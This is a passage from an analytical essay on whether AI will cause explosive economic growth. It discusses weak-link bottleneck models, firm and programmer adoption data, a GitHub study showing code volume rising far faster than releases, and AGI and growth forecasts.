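The evidence behind these numbers is thin in places. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also mark the paper as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written a little over three months after the version described here, puts growth in the fastest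 scenario at 13% by 2040.

The same post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger accepts that human labour limits output today but thinks robots will match a typical person at general work by about 2030, after which the remaining weak links will be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients at night and rewiring old buildings for several decades. The blogger thinks software no longer holds robots back much and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. That could be true, but the post's main evidence is METR's chart of time horizons, which covers work on a computer.

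*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the disagreement mainly to bottlenecks. Someone who expects AI to do nearly every task soon can accept most of Jones's model and still reject his dates.

AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stays slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system. Under Karnofsky's definition, a large enough catastrophe would count as transformative even if growth never rose above 3%.

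### What companies and programmers did by 2026

Data on AI use can test some of these claims. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question whose wording did not change. If adoption follows a simple S-curve at that pace, half of all firms will use AI a little over three years later, and 90% after about nine. That would be faster than the adoption of electricity, which took decades.

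Adoption at that pace would still be too slow to cause explosive growth by itself. Suppose AI doubled the output of every firm that used it, and all firms were the same size. As adoption rose from 22% to 90% over nine years, total output would grow by about 5% a year. Reaching 30% annual growth would require much larger gains within each firm. The Census figure also measures only how many firms use AI, not how much of their work it does.

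Programmers have adopted AI much faster. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that by early 2025 American programmers used AI for 29% of their new code, up from 5% three years earlier. The Chinese share was only 12%. Software is therefore the best place to look for early effects on output.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for them in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread, and compared how much each produced afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

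| Measure | Output after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 |
| Files changed | × 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | × 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | × 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | × 1.3 |

The gain from AI shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same kind of weak-link model that Jones uses. People still have to review changes and decide what to release. The estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume.

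The results from app stores are weaker still. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces studied and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet, and the data do not show which.

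The study supports Jones on how weak links work today, but it gives less evidence about how long they will last. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%, so newer tools do more for the final product. Some of the gap could be a delay, since programmers may release code weeks or months after writing it, and agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz 2026). The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which could include some of the most valuable work.

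These data therefore partly support both sides. Programmers adopted AI within a few years, which is faster than *AI as Normal Technology* would suggest for the economy as a whole, but a 17-fold increase in code led to only a 30% increase in releases. Anyone who measured AI's economic effect by the amount of code it writes would have greatly overestimated it.

### Current forecasts

Most forecasts that give dates are about what AI will be able to do, and only a few are about economic growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, but each forecast defines it differently.

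The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%.

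Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give much earlier dates for easier targets. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second target requires a system to pass a set of tests, including some tasks for robots and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify it as an AI. Passing these tests is probably easier than outperforming skilled professionals in every non-physical job, which could explain part of the gap of 15 to 18 years between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The gap may also reflect differences between the two groups of forecasters.

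These dates can move later even as AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse record that in February 2025 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was mid-2030. By July 2026 the forecast date was more than two years later, although METR's time horizons had grown faster than their long-run trend over that period. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

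AI Futures, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies more on METR's trend. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. If a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the second half of 2028. At the slower rate that METR fitted to all models since 2019, it would reach that length around the start of 2030. Neither date is a forecast of when AI will transform the economy, because both extend the trend far beyond METR's reliable range and refer to a 50% success rate, mostly on software tasks.

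The table sets these forecasts beside those for growth. They predict different events, so the dates can't be averaged.

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | a system passes a set of mental and robotic tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Bayesian Investor | growth of at least 30% a year | by 2040 |
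| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | growth near 10% a year | 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | growth of 2.5% a year | 2075 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | widespread automation, then explosive growth | about even odds by 2100 |
| Economists in Davidson's survey | average growth per person below 5% a year until 2100 | at least 90% likely |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these definitions. AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard would still leave physical work to people. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3, such AI might add a few percentage points to growth for a decade. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2032 and still doubt that growth will reach 30% by 2050.

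The forecasters disagree less about B than their dates suggest. Jones and Tonetti, like Erdil and Besiroglu, find that growth explodes if machines can eventually do every essential task, and Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. The economists in his survey mostly extended a trend in which B is close to 0, and nobody asked them what would happen if machines could replace workers.

Jones and Bayesian Investor both expect growth to accelerate, but they differ by decades on when machines will remove the bottlenecks by taking over the last tasks that need people. They can't settle this by watching economic growth, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years as one that never will. Progress in robots that do unfamiliar physical work would be much earlier evidence, as would the number of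 software releases starting to catch up with the amount of code.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about adoption. Slow adoption delays the benefits of new technology in any case. It also slows invention if most progress depends on trying things in hospitals, factories and homes, but not if AI researchers can invent, test and improve technology largely within their own laboratories.
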